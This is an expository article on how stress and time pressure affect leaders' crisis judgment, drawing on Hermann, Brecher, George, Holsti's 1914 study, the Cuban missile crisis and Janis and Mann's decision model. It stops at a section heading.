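# How time pressure and stress affect leaders' judgment in crises

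## What are crisis, stress and cognitive rigidity?

Heads of government, military commanders and other leaders sometimes have to make major decisions quickly, under threat and with ambiguous information. Since the 1960s, political scientists and psychologists have studied how these conditions affect judgment. According to much of their work, acute stress and short deadlines make leaders see fewer options, hold their beliefs more rigidly and lean toward the most alarming reading of an unclear event. Other researchers have found that leaders often cope well. The subject now also covers artificial intelligence, since AI systems can fail quickly and leaders may turn to them for advice.

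At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command center called Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The caller said an Air Force warning system had detected a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. It was a false alarm, but Odom told Brzezinski that it had made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The quotation comes from *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), an introduction to a set of White House records published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

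Robert Gates, a former member of the White House staff and later head of the CIA, recounted in a memoir how Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but he held off calling Carter until Odom could confirm the launch and the targets. In a second call, Odom put the number of missiles at 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

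The details of the story are less certain than its outline. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) dates the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November, when software simulating an attack appeared on the live displays. The June alarm came from a failed 46-cent chip. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski and published it in 1996, so he may have combined details from the two nights.

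### Two definitions of crisis

Officials use the word "crisis" for almost anything urgent. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told a Senate subcommittee that the world had gone through forty-seven international political crises between 1961 and the middle of 1966. The political scientist Charles Hermann wanted a narrower class of events that researchers could compare. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969), he defined a crisis as a situation that threatens decision makers' high-priority goals, leaves them little time before events change their choices, and takes them by surprise. He hypothesized that all three together change how a government decides, and that one or two alone do not have the same effect.

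In Hermann's scheme, the way officials decide depends heavily on whether the threat surprises them. When the threat is high and time is short but officials expected the trouble, he expected a "reflexive" decision, in which they carry out an existing plan. His example is the Berlin blockade of 1948. The Soviets had been restricting traffic to the city since January, and by early April the American general Lucius Clay had proposed an airlift. When the Soviets began to stop traffic on 24 June, Clay called for an airlift to start the next day. When a high threat surprises officials but they have plenty of time, Hermann expected them to look for something new. In February 1947, for example, Britain abruptly announced that it would stop its aid to Greece, and the fifteen weeks of work that followed in Washington ended in the Marshall Plan.

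Michael Brecher, who directed a large comparative project on international crises, disagreed with Hermann's definition. In a 1979 article that Boin (2008) reprinted in *Crisis Management*, Brecher kept the threat, which he widened to "basic values", and dropped surprise. He replaced short time with finite time and added a high perceived probability of war. As a rule of thumb he set "high" at fifty percent or more, though he allowed that a jump from ten percent to thirty might weigh on leaders just as much. His counterexamples to Hermann were Berlin in 1961, which lasted three months, and Israel in 1967, which lasted three weeks. Neither surprised the leaders concerned. Brecher argued that they felt pressure because they knew they could not put off a decision forever. By his account, Hermann had conceded by 1977 that a crisis need not involve surprise.

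The choice of definition determines which cases count as evidence. Brecher's definition includes crises in which leaders had weeks to consult and reconsider. A collection of such cases could easily make leaders look good without revealing much about situations like Odom's four or five minutes. Hermann's definition excludes slow crises, which biases the sample toward hurried decisions. Because Brecher requires that war be likely, his definition also excludes bank runs, epidemics, industrial accidents and most conceivable failures of AI systems.

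Surprise may still belong in the definition of a crisis, as a feature that varies from case to case. In *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, Margaret Hermann and Dayton (2014) examined 81 crises that crossed borders and found that the urgency and surprise policymakers perceived both helped shape how they made decisions. A definition that covers all these cases would describe a crisis as a situation that leaders see as threatening important values and leaving little time to respond, and that often takes them by surprise.

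### Stress is a response

People speak of "a stressful situation" as if the stress were in the situation. Alexander George, a Stanford political scientist who wrote widely on presidential decision making, thought that this habit confused the research. For George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, stress is the anxiety or fear a person feels on perceiving a severe threat to something they value. An event does nothing to a decision directly. It has to pass through a chain:

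situation → perceived threat to values → anxiety or fear → coping pattern → information processing → choice

Each link can differ from person to person. *Cognitive Performance Under Stress*, a review by Yates, Klatzky and Young for the US National Research Council, gives the example of a surgical attendant who doesn't know that the heart monitor is malfunctioning. The attendant perceives no threat to the patient and so feels no stress, however grave the danger. People can also react differently to a false alarm. Officers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that ran the warning computers, later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had thought the November 1979 warning very probably false. Someone who knew only the reported number of missiles, and heard it over a telephone in the dark, had much more reason to be afraid.

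By the time George wrote, researchers were paying increasing attention to coping, meaning whatever a person does to manage the fear and the task together. A bad first reaction does not necessarily lead to a bad decision. When Harry Truman heard that China had entered the Korean War, he impulsively blamed his Republican opponents, then settled down to deal with the news. George thought such a defensive reflex can even help, by giving a badly shaken person time to recover. Truman had that time, but a president with five minutes to decide would not. A short deadline can prevent the recovery that would otherwise have corrected the first reaction, which seems the best reason to study short deadlines and stress together.

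Time pressure is different from stress. Yates and colleagues describe an experiment by a researcher named Rothstein in which students had six seconds to predict a number from the heights of two bars. The students missed some responses, so they evidently doubted that they could answer in time, but they had nothing to lose except perhaps a little pride. They were under time pressure with hardly any stress, as is the case with most laboratory deadlines.

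### Clock time, felt time and the decision window

Time pressure is the feeling of having less time than a decision needs. In Brecher's example, a 48-hour deadline will hardly trouble leaders who can resolve the problem in 24 hours, but it will dominate everything they do if they need 96. Hermann compared the crises in Korea in 1950 and Cuba in 1962. Truman took about five days from his first meeting on the North Korean invasion to the decision to commit ground troops, and John F. Kennedy took a week from his first meeting on the Soviet missiles to the order for a blockade. Hermann saw some evidence that the difference felt larger to the people involved than it was.

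Felt pressure can also lead people to use less time than they have. In *Crisis Management*, Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) surveyed more than a hundred studies for the US Office of Naval Research. They considered it well supported that the more time pressure people perceive, the fewer alternatives they consider and the more likely they are to decide before they have to and to choose wrongly. They set a low bar for support, requiring two sound studies and either some study of real decisions or an intuitive fit with such decisions. Still, an objective deadline does not explain why people who feel short of time would decide before they have to.

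How much clock time a leader has is a matter of subtraction. Someone, or some machine, must detect the event and verify it. Someone must reach the leader and explain it, and afterwards other people must carry out the order. All of this comes out of the time before harm occurs, and what remains for judgment is the decision window:

decision window = time before harm − (detection + verification + communication + carrying out the order)

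If missiles will land in thirty minutes, roughly the time Brzezinski assumed, a president would have about five minutes to decide how to respond. A 1975 Project RAND report, summarized by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The times for the other steps are illustrative: two minutes to detect the launch, eight to verify it, and eight to reach the president and explain. That leaves 30 − (2 + 8 + 8 + 7) = 5 minutes, within the range of three to seven that Gates reported. If verification takes twelve minutes instead of eight, only one minute remains.

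When missiles are launched from submarines, the time left for a leader to decide can be zero or less. One American radar system of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning of a launch off the North American coast. If American missiles needed seven minutes to launch, a president who wanted to fire them before impact had no time to think.

Governments have some control over how long leaders have to decide. The thirty minutes above apply only if the president means to launch before the enemy's warheads arrive; a president willing to retaliate afterwards has longer. According to a critique from within the Carter administration, a president could decide on retaliation in a few minutes, but policy should not force the choice to be that fast. In an interview for Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear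 forces, says that the standard Russian procedure is to wait for detonations on Russian territory. This is one of his reasons for doubting the popular story that a Norwegian research rocket brought Boris Yeltsin to the brink of war in 1995.

Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how warning systems process and verify information and present it to leaders. Any minutes saved that way would give leaders more time to decide only if no other step used them up.

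### What stress may do to judgment

George was pulling together a literature that owed a great deal to Ole Holsti, Irving Janis and Leon Mann. Holsti, a political scientist, worked on a Stanford project about how international crises unfold. He studied records from the weeks before the First World War to see what European leaders perceived and wrote as the pressure on them grew. Janis, an American psychologist, had studied fear and stress in individuals before he turned to small groups of policymakers. In 1972 he introduced the idea of groupthink, in which a close group's striving for agreement crowds out critical thought. Mann, an Australian psychologist, wrote *Decision Making* (1977) with Janis. The book describes the ways people cope with a hard choice and when each leads to careful or careless thinking.

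From this work George drew up a list of what acute stress does to complex decisions, in four groups.

| Effect | What George expected to see |
| --- | --- |
| Impaired attention and perception | Leaders miss important aspects of the crisis and overlook conflicts among their own values. They see fewer alternatives, not necessarily the best ones, and fall back on solutions that worked before. |
| Increased cognitive rigidity | They improvise badly and think in stereotypes. They resist information that challenges their beliefs, and they tolerate ambiguity so poorly that they stop searching and decide too early. |
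| Shortened and narrowed perspective | They give less thought to long-range consequences and to side effects. |
| Shifting the burden to the opponent | They believe that they have few options left themselves and that the other side has the power to prevent disaster. |

George presented these as effects that researchers had already noted, and Holsti's study of 1914 reports many of them, but it is safer to treat them as claims that still need testing. Cognitive rigidity, for example, means holding to existing beliefs and familiar responses when new information calls for revising them, and it is difficult to judge when information does call for that. The NORAD officers who doubted a report of a massive Soviet attack set aside information that clashed with their expectations, and they were right. To call a leader rigid, a researcher has to show that the information was good enough to justify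 a change of mind, without relying on how things turned out.

Stress can be blamed for problems that have other causes. Rivalry between government departments, for example, can hide options from a president even when there is no crisis. No one had a direct measure of how much stress a given leader was under, either. George admitted that the historical studies could not easily distinguish moderate stress from acute stress. This is a serious gap because he also thought that moderate stress can improve people's decisions.

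## What did Holsti find in the records of 1914 and 1962?

Holsti could not measure the stress of leaders who had died long ago, so he used dates as a proxy. He assumed that Europe's leaders were under more stress in the last week before the First World War than in the month before that. In *The 1914 Case*, Holsti (1965) compared their messages from the two periods to see whether stress changed how they thought about time and their choices.

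The July crisis began on 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. For more than three weeks little happened in public. On 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour limit, and on 28 July it declared war on Serbia. Russia, which backed Serbia, mobilized its army. Germany, Austria-Hungary's ally, declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later. Britain declared war on Germany on 4 August, after German troops invaded Belgium.

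### Turning telegrams into numbers

Holsti worked from the published diplomatic documents of Austria-Hungary, Germany, France, Britain and Russia. *Violencia y hostilidad*, a companion study of the 1914 crisis by Holsti, Brody and North, used only documents signed by people who could commit their country's resources to foreign policy, and included every one available from 27 June to 4 August. It excluded the collections that governments had published during the dispute over war guilt, because those contained forgeries, alterations and gaps.

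The researchers then broke the documents into single statements, which they called perceptions. For each one they recorded who was perceiving, whom they perceived, what action or attitude they saw, and its target. The 1914 documents yielded more than 5,000 perceptions. The 1965 paper used those about time and about what a government could or could not do. A minister who wrote that he had to mobilize but that the enemy could still stop the war was describing his own options as closed and the enemy's as open. The coders largely agreed with one another, with a reliability of 0.87 where 1 means perfect agreement, though they could all have misjudged what a minister really believed.

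Next, Holsti divided the crisis into twelve periods, each with about a twelfth of the documents. The early periods cover days or weeks and the later ones mostly a single day. Holsti and colleagues used the same division when they scored statements for hostility on a scale from 1 to 9. Their averages were:

| Period in 1914 | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Britain, France and Russia |
| --- | --- | --- |
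| 27 June–2 July | 3.46 | 3.67 |
| 3–16 July | 3.63 | 4.22 |
| 17–20 July | 3.79 | 4.00 |
| 21–25 July | 4.13 | 4.25 |
| 26 July | 4.84 | 5.07 |
| 27 July | 4.09 | 4.93 |
| 28 July | 4.83 | 5.61 |
| 29 July | 4.99 | 5.42 |
| 30 July | 5.50 | 5.44 |
| 31 July | 5.80 | 5.58 |
| 1–2 August | 6.89 | 5.70 |
| 3–4 August | 6.42 | 6.10 |

To test whether references to time had become more frequent, Holsti compared the seven periods up to 28 July with the five from 29 July onwards. He used the Mann-Whitney test, which depends only on rank order. Each early period is paired with each late one, making 35 pairs, and the test statistic, U, is the number of pairs in which the late period scores lower. If every late period scores higher than every early one, U is 0, which would happen by chance once in 792 times.

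For example, all five late hostility scores on the German and Austro-Hungarian side are higher than all seven early ones, so the test statistic U is 0. On the other side, the score for 28 July (5.61) is higher than those for the next three days, so U is 3. Chance would give a U of 3 or less 7 times in 792, or a little under one percent of the time.

These small probabilities are easy to overrate because the test treats the twelve periods as independent observations, whereas in a crisis each day's telegrams reply to those of the day before. Any quantity that rose steadily through July, such as the number of soldiers on trains, would also pass the test. A significant result shows that the last week differed from the weeks before it, which few historians would have doubted, but it doesn't show that stress was the reason.

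The scores suggest that leaders' words bore at least some relation to their acts, which critics of this kind of research had questioned. Holsti and colleagues also rated how violent each side's actions were, and hostility and violence correlated at 0.64 across 24 observations (twelve periods for each alliance). None of the other attitudes they scored, such as friendship or frustration, predicted violent action as well.

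### Time, options and messages

Holsti's first hypothesis was that as stress rises, leaders pay more attention to time and care more about the immediate future than the distant one. The documents contain good examples of this shift. In early July, Count Hoyos, the Austrian official who went to Berlin to secure German support, was thinking in years and believed his country's position was worsening with time. The Austrian chief of staff, Conrad, took the same long view. He said war would have been "a game with open cards" in 1908–09 and the chances had still been good in 1912–13, but now it was a sheer gamble.

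By the end of July 1914, leaders were counting time in hours. On 29 July Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, warned Germany that Britain would have to decide very fast if it had to intervene. Winston Churchill, who ran the navy, called up the naval reserves on 1 August although the Cabinet had refused consent that day. Kaiser Wilhelm II calculated that Russian torpedo boats could close the straits out of the Baltic within sixteen hours. The Russian Baltic fleet was much weaker than Germany's. It was mobilizing only because Tsar Nicholas II had written "and Baltic" on a list of forces, and none of his ministers had pointed out that Germany would take this as a hostile act.

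Holsti's second set of hypotheses was that leaders under stress would see their own options shrink and their adversaries' options grow. In 1914, Grey and the Kaiser each thought the other's government could save the peace with a simple act. Grey believed that mediation could start at once if only Germany would "press the button", and the Kaiser believed that a serious word from London to St Petersburg and Paris would calm things immediately. Leaders also thought their allies had little choice. According to one German document, Austria-Hungary had to enforce its demands on Serbia or give up being a great power.

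In *An Analysis of Crisis Decision-Making*, Vanderelst (1969) tested the same hypotheses on American documents from the weeks before the Spanish-American War of 1898. Vanderelst read Holsti's results as support for both ideas, with time and alternatives as the key factors. Stress and time pressure can also increase each other. Shapiro and Gilbert reported that people under stress tend to overestimate how much time has passed, so they feel more rushed and hence more stressed.

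Holsti also expected a surge of messages, and there was one. The first three of the twelve periods cover 24 days and hold about a quarter of the documents, while the six days from 26 to 31 July hold about half. Leaders therefore produced documents in those six days at roughly eight times the earlier daily rate. In the first four days of August the rate fell by half, as governments stopped negotiating and went to war.

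It is harder to tell whether the surge overloaded anyone. To test this, Holsti needed to know how many messages a foreign ministry could handle, a problem he discussed but did not solve. He also looked at style, with a hypothesis close to the political scientist Harold Lasswell's prediction that language grows terse when people recognize a crisis as serious. But a minister may send a terse telegram because he is busy rather than frightened.

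### The Kaiser's and the Tsar's last chance

On 29 July 1914, Tsar Nicholas asked his cousin Kaiser Wilhelm to restrain Austria-Hungary, and warned that he himself would soon be forced into measures that would lead to war. In a note on the exchange, Wilhelm exclaimed that he must now mobilize too, and added that Nicholas had taken the responsibility upon himself by announcing such measures.

Two days later their telegrams crossed. In the text printed by The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, Wilhelm wrote that responsibility for his empire's safety "forces preventive measures of defence upon me", and told Nicholas that peace "may still be maintained by you" if Russia stopped its military preparations. Nicholas wrote that he was far from wishing war, but that stopping the preparations was technically impossible because Austria's mobilization had made them obligatory.

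These messages are easy to code. Wilhelm described his own options as closed ("forces upon me") and Nicholas's as open ("maintained by you"). Nicholas also described his own options as closed ("technically impossible"), and his earlier plea to restrain Austria implied that Wilhelm still had some. Each man used the word "forced" to explain his own actions, but Wilhelm took it as an admission of guilt when Nicholas used it.

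Vanderelst, following Holsti, explained this with the psychologist Leon Festinger's idea of dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with what they know. A leader who knows that war means destruction but still follows a policy that leads to it can ease the discomfort by deciding that the choice belongs to someone else.

Wilhelm and Nicholas could also have been bargaining. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, had described the advantage of leaving the other side the last clear chance to avoid disaster. If one side can no longer stop, the side that still can has a strong reason to do so. Holsti thought the generals' conduct in both capitals proved that neither monarch was merely bluffing. That seems right, but the monarchs could have been using sincere threats as a tactic.

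### Was stress the cause?

Leaders have good reason to claim they had no choice, whether or not they felt that way. Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), an exchange between the historian John Röhl and the political scientist Jack Levy, describes a "war council" in Berlin in December 1912 at which the German chief of staff said of war, "the sooner the better". An admiral complained in his diary that the general had not drawn the logical conclusion, which was to give Russia or France an ultimatum that would start the war "with right on our side". So at least one senior officer had thought about how to make a war look like the other side's fault well before the July crisis.

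To check whether the documents had been written to influence foreign governments or the public, Holsti looked separately at the most private ones, which circulated only among the decision-makers. These included the Kaiser's notes in the margins of dispatches and the minutes of Sir Eyre Crowe at the Foreign Office. They did not differ materially from the rest, so it is unlikely that the whole pattern was meant for outsiders, but officials also justify themselves to their colleagues and to themselves.

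They also do so long after the deadline has passed. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, was out of office by February 1918, when he explained his policy to the politician Conrad Haussmann. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, quotes him on the rivalries and the isolation that "forced us to adopt a policy of utmost risk". Since he could say this when he no longer had a decision to make, the same words in a telegram of 31 July are weak evidence that acute stress had narrowed the sender's view.

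Some options really had closed. Russia had no plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone, and its generals refused to improvise one. One of them, Dobrorolski, said that once the government chose the moment to mobilize, "there is no going back". Tsar Nicholas wavered until his foreign minister, Sazonov, and another general browbeat him into ordering general mobilization. Sazonov then told the chief of staff that he could smash his telephone and disappear for the rest of the day, so that Nicholas could not change his mind again.

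Something similar happened in Berlin. At the last minute the Kaiser wanted to send the whole army east and leave France alone. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that no one could improvise the movement of a million men. The German staff had stopped updating its eastern deployment plan in 1913, so the option was largely gone a year before the stress of the July crisis.

Holsti's coding counts a statement such as "we cannot stop now" as a perception of closed options whether or not it is true. Both monarchs tried to improvise under great pressure, but their generals and the generals' plans stopped them, which complicates the idea of cognitive rigidity. Railway timetables can't be the whole explanation, because Holsti and colleagues found that hostility had risen steadily before any of the mobilizations. Leaders were therefore reacting at first to threats and diplomatic moves rather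 than to troops.

Military doctrine also competes with stress as an explanation for the leaders' urgency in 1914. Van Evera (1984) argued in *The Cult of the Offensive* that Europe's soldiers and statesmen greatly overrated the advantages of attacking. Even a calm officer had good reason to worry about delay if he believed that whoever struck first would win. Holsti observed that in the final week leaders increasingly believed their enemies could and would deliver a sudden crippling blow, although no country in 1914 was able to. Stress may have made that belief more vivid, but the doctrine existed before the crisis.

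Many historians think the main decisions of 1914 were deliberate. Herwig argues in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?* that small groups of men in each capital chose war as a means to an end. Röhl goes further and sees a "carefully-laid but disastrously miscalculated plan" by German leaders. Holsti and his colleagues at Stanford started from nearly the opposite view, seeing few signs that any responsible politician in Europe wanted or expected war that year. Holsti did acknowledge the opposing argument, citing a 1941 article by the sociologist Theodore Abel, who held that governments decide on war by careful calculation, far in advance.

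One piece of the Stanford researchers' evidence seems to contradict the view that leaders calculate their chances before going to war. German leaders knew that they could not win a war on two fronts, and went to war anyway. This evidence rests partly on the memoirs of Admiral Tirpitz, who wrote that the government had been convinced from the start that its cause was hopeless. But he published them in 1919, after Germany's defeat, when he had a strong motive to blame the politicians.

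The two sides of the dispute are partly discussing different weeks of the crisis. Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support on 5 and 6 July, and Vienna then took until the 23rd to deliver its ultimatum. All of this falls in Holsti's low-stress period, when a senior British official still expected the crisis to pass. Acute stress is a poor explanation for choices that leaders made with time to spare. Austria-Hungary also created much of the later time pressure by waiting 25 days after the assassination to deliver the ultimatum and then giving Serbia two days to reply.

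Stress more plausibly explains why nobody managed to turn back. On 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's conciliatory answer and wrote that "every reason for war drops away". On 30 July Bethmann Hollweg urged Vienna to accept mediation. Both efforts failed. But even here, leaders who described fewer and fewer options may have been right. Levy, who had analyzed the crisis with rational choice theory, concluded that war was already likely when the Archduke died, and that leaders had little room to maneuver and less as the crisis went on.

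Holsti turned this research into a book, *Crisis, Escalation, War*. Latouche (1972) reviewed it in *Holsti, Ole R., Crisis, Escalation and War* and asked whether anyone could understand a crisis by studying only how it unfolds. He wanted some account of imperialism, domination and class struggle, and thought Holsti had focused on details and neglected the broader context. He still admired the method. Some readers would complain that the statistics only confirmed what everybody knew, but Latouche thought it worth backing common sense with firmer evidence and finding out where it stops being true.

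The underlying problem is that Holsti inferred stress from the date and from the emotional tone of the same documents in which he looked for its effects. We can't tell from the date whether the Kaiser was frightened, furious or pleased with himself on 31 July.

### October 1962

In his book Holsti compared July 1914 with the Cuban missile crisis, which ended without war. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. President Kennedy heard the news on 16 October and called together a group of advisers who became known as the ExComm (Executive Committee). Intelligence specialists thought the missiles would be ready to fire in about ten days. According to Alexander George's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, one of Kennedy's first decisions was to use all of that time and let nobody hurry him.

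At first most of the advisers favored an air strike. Over the next few days they considered doing nothing, putting diplomatic pressure on Moscow, approaching Fidel Castro in secret, blockading Cuba, bombing it and invading it. They split into groups to write papers for the strike and for the blockade, then exchanged the papers and criticized each other's arguments. By 20 October Kennedy had settled on a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and he announced it two days later.

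Like the telegrams of 1914, the blockade left the next move to the adversary. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had to decide whether to send his ships through it. But Kennedy could still bomb, negotiate or wait, whereas Wilhelm and Nicholas each told the other that he could do nothing more himself. Holsti found that the Americans also felt short of time. Unlike the leaders of 1914, they tried to slow events down and thought about what Khrushchev could accept.

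Holsti, Brody and North had already applied the hostility method to the 1962 crisis in *Measuring Effect and Action in International Reaction Models*. In their model, one government perceives another's acts, states its intentions and acts in turn. On 29 July 1914, for example, Russia ordered a partial mobilization to deter Austria-Hungary. German leaders took it as a serious threat, threatened within hours to mobilize too, and did so three days later. In 1962 both sides made threats and then backed away. The three researchers had admitted that they could learn little from the 1914 data about when an exchange of threats would end that way, since in 1914 it never did.

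The contrast between 1914 and 1962 is real, but it is a poor test of what stress does, because Kennedy had more time. For almost a week, the public and, as far as he knew, the Soviets were unaware that he had found the missiles. No one in Europe had a comparable period after 28 July 1914. In a television interview in December 1962, Kennedy said that if he and his advisers had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, they would probably not have chosen as prudently. With less time, the same people might well have bombed Cuba.

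Saturday 27 October is a fairer comparison with the end of July 1914. By then the crisis was public and work on the missile sites was nearly finished. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane that day without permission from Moscow, and the military chiefs wanted to attack, but Kennedy held back. He replied to a conciliatory letter from Khrushchev, and that evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy's handling of that Saturday is better evidence of good judgment under pressure than the orderly discussion of options the week before, though by some accounts not everyone in the group coped with the strain.

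The first accounts came largely from people who had served Kennedy, and later accounts are less flattering. Robert Kennedy privately promised the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its own missiles from Turkey. Most of the ExComm did not know about the promise, and those who did concealed it for years. The president secretly recorded many of the meetings. On the tapes, Robert Kennedy sounds much more warlike on the first day than in his posthumous memoir, and at one point he wonders aloud about staging an incident as a pretext.

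Kennedy eventually compromised over the American missiles in Turkey, but he had first argued that a compromise would reduce the risk of war for the moment and raise it later. On that reasoning, standing firm did not conflict with avoiding war. George expected a similar flaw in the reasoning of leaders under stress, who overlook conflicts among their own values.

Although the advisers searched carefully and argued well, they still came close to a catastrophe they could not foresee, because their information was badly wrong. Cuba held about 42,000 Soviet troops, several times as many as American intelligence believed. Nobody in the room knew that nuclear warheads for short-range battlefield weapons had already reached the island, where an invasion force might have faced them.

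Some accounts explain the outcome with little reference to stress. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained the same decisions in turn as rational policy, as the product of organizations' routines, and as the result of bargaining among officials. Kim and Martín (2021), in *At the Brink of Nuclear War*, followed the thinking of leading ExComm members up to the quarantine decision and asked whether the United States could feasibly have retaliated against a nuclear-armed opponent. Fear of nuclear war gave Kennedy a strong reason for caution that the Kaiser did not have. Kennedy had also just read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's popular history of how Europe went to war in 1914, and did not want anyone to write a similar book about him.

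The two crises differed in the weapons and the time available, and the leaders in 1962 knew about what had happened in 1914. Two cases cannot show how often stress leads to disaster, but Holsti did not think the practical danger depended on a high frequency. He wrote that if later research found the pattern of 1914 in only one crisis out of ten, a social scientist might reject the hypotheses, but he did not think anyone else should find that figure reassuring in a world with nuclear weapons.

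## How do Janis and Mann explain poor choices under pressure?

Holsti showed how leaders' descriptions of their options changed as war came closer. In *Decision Making* (1977), Janis and Mann tried to explain the psychology behind such changes. They argued that a hard choice is itself stressful because the person wants to take a course of action and to reject it at the same time, which they called decisional conflict. The stress is greater if the person expects to give up many goals or important ones, or if a new threat appears when they are already committed to a course.

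Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, traced Janis and Mann's theory to earlier research on how people react to warnings of serious illness, floods, tornadoes and air raids. Janis and Mann (1977) applied the theory to disaster warnings in *Emergency Decision Making*. Their book, published the same year, extends it to any decision that worries the person at least mildly, including those executives make in routine meetings.

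### Four questions

In the model, the way people decide depends on how they answer four questions:

1. Are the risks serious if I carry on as before? If not, the person carries on without looking at alternatives (unconflicted adherence).
2. Are the risks serious if I change course? If not, the person takes the most obvious alternative without much checking (unconflicted change).
3. Can I realistically hope to find something better than the options I can see? If not, the person tries to escape the problem (defensive avoidance).
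4. Is there enough time to find it? If not, the person searches frantically and grabs a way out (hypervigilance). If there is, the person searches thoroughly and weighs the options before choosing (vigilance).

The answers to these questions are beliefs and can be wrong. Janis and Mann regard every pattern except vigilance as defective, which seems harsh on people who correctly see nothing to worry about. For example, the NORAD officers who rightly doubted the missile warning of November 1979 in effect answered no to the first question.

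Suppose a mayor learns that the dam above her town may fail and flood the lower streets. Staying is dangerous, but so is leaving, because the only road out runs through an icy gorge and some hospital patients might not survive the journey. She thinks there may be a better plan, perhaps using the school on the hill, but she hasn't worked it out. Her engineers say she has a day before she must give an order.

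She answers yes to all four questions, so the model predicts vigilance. Now suppose the engineers tell her she has ten minutes. Only her answer to the fourth question changes to no, and the model now predicts hypervigilance.

Janis and Mann defined vigilance by seven criteria and suggested that each could be scored from zero to ten. The mayor's two evenings might go like this:

| Criterion | With a day | With ten minutes |
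| --- | --- | --- |
| Consider a wide range of alternatives | She looks at the road, the school, the hospital's upper floors and lowering the reservoir. | She thinks of the road and the school. |
| Consider all the goals and values at stake | She thinks about the patients, the lower town and the farms that water from the reservoir would flood. | She thinks about getting people away from the water. |
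| Weigh the costs, risks and benefits of each alternative | She estimates how many people each plan might put in danger. | She pictures a bus sliding off the road. |
| Search hard for new information | She sends someone to inspect the road and asks how many people the school can hold. | She asks everyone in the room at once and hears half of the answers. |
| Take in new information and expert advice, even when it is unwelcome | A doctor says that most patients can travel, and she changes her mind about them. | The doctor says the same thing, and she doesn't take it in. |
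| Re-examine all the alternatives before choosing, including rejected ones | She reconsiders the road, which she had ruled out. | She switches from the school to the road and back without comparing them. |
| Plan how to carry out the choice and what to do if it goes wrong | She arranges buses, and shelter in case the road closes. | She sends everyone to the school without finding out whether it has room. |

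The right-hand column follows Janis's later description of hypervigilance, which George quotes. A person close to panic keeps switching between options, then grabs a makeshift plan because it offers quick relief.

A calm mayor with only ten minutes to decide would also score badly on most of these criteria. She might deliberately take the first plan that looked good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. To show that panic does harm, a researcher would have to compare a frightened person with a calm one who has the same ten minutes. Comparing people who have ten minutes with people who have a day mixes the effect of fear with the effect of having less time.

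The psychologists Beach and Mitchell had a less emotional explanation for careless decisions. In 1978 they proposed that people choose a method of deciding by balancing their wish to be right against the time and effort the method takes. On this account, the mayor uses a simple method because a complicated one would take too much time and effort. Tait reports that two other psychologists, Einhorn and Hogarth, objected that working out this balance also takes effort, so people would first have to decide whether it was worth working out, and so on without end. Janis and Mann's explanation avoids this regress because nobody has to choose to be frightened. But people in a hurry might just simplify out of habit, without fear or calculation.

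### Losing hope and losing time

Now give the mayor back her day, and take away her hope. The engineers tell her that they can't lower the reservoir and that the hill under the school is unstable. She is left with two terrible options and believes that there is no third. In this case the model predicts defensive avoidance, which can take three forms:

- **Procrastination.** She decides to wait for the morning's measurements and puts the dam out of her mind until then.
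- **Shifting responsibility.** She says that the decision belongs to the company that owns the dam.
- **Bolstering.** She settles on staying and talks herself into it. The dam has stood for sixty years, she reasons, and the road is a death trap.

The model predicts two failures. If the mayor has too little time, she acts too hastily. If she loses hope of finding a better plan, she puts the decision off or leaves it to somebody else. A longer deadline would help in the first case, but in the second she would probably waste the extra time, because she would still have no reason to think a better plan exists.

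The two failures can be hard to tell apart, because bolstering can also make people hasty. George noted that leaders may bolster when a strict deadline prevents them from putting off a decision. To end the discomfort, they may rush to a final choice instead of using the time left to get more information and advice. Subordinates who flatter the leader, or who are just as stressed, can make this worse by praising the favored option. Bolstering would help explain Shapiro and Gilbert's finding that people who feel short of time often decide before they have to.

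Shifting responsibility doesn't always cause delay. If the Kaiser and the Tsar sincerely believed in July 1914 that peace depended on the other, their messages look more like defensive avoidance than hypervigilance. But the armies went on mobilizing while each man waited for the other to act.

A short deadline can also take away hope. Tait describes hypervigilant people as beginning to lose hope of finding a solution in time. If the mayor loses hope because she has only ten minutes, she could answer no to the third question, and the model would then predict avoidance instead of panic. The two predictions stay distinct only if "hope" means the belief that a better solution exists, whether or not there is time to find it. The model then implies that short deadlines make people panic only if they still believe a better solution exists.

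### Tests outside the laboratory

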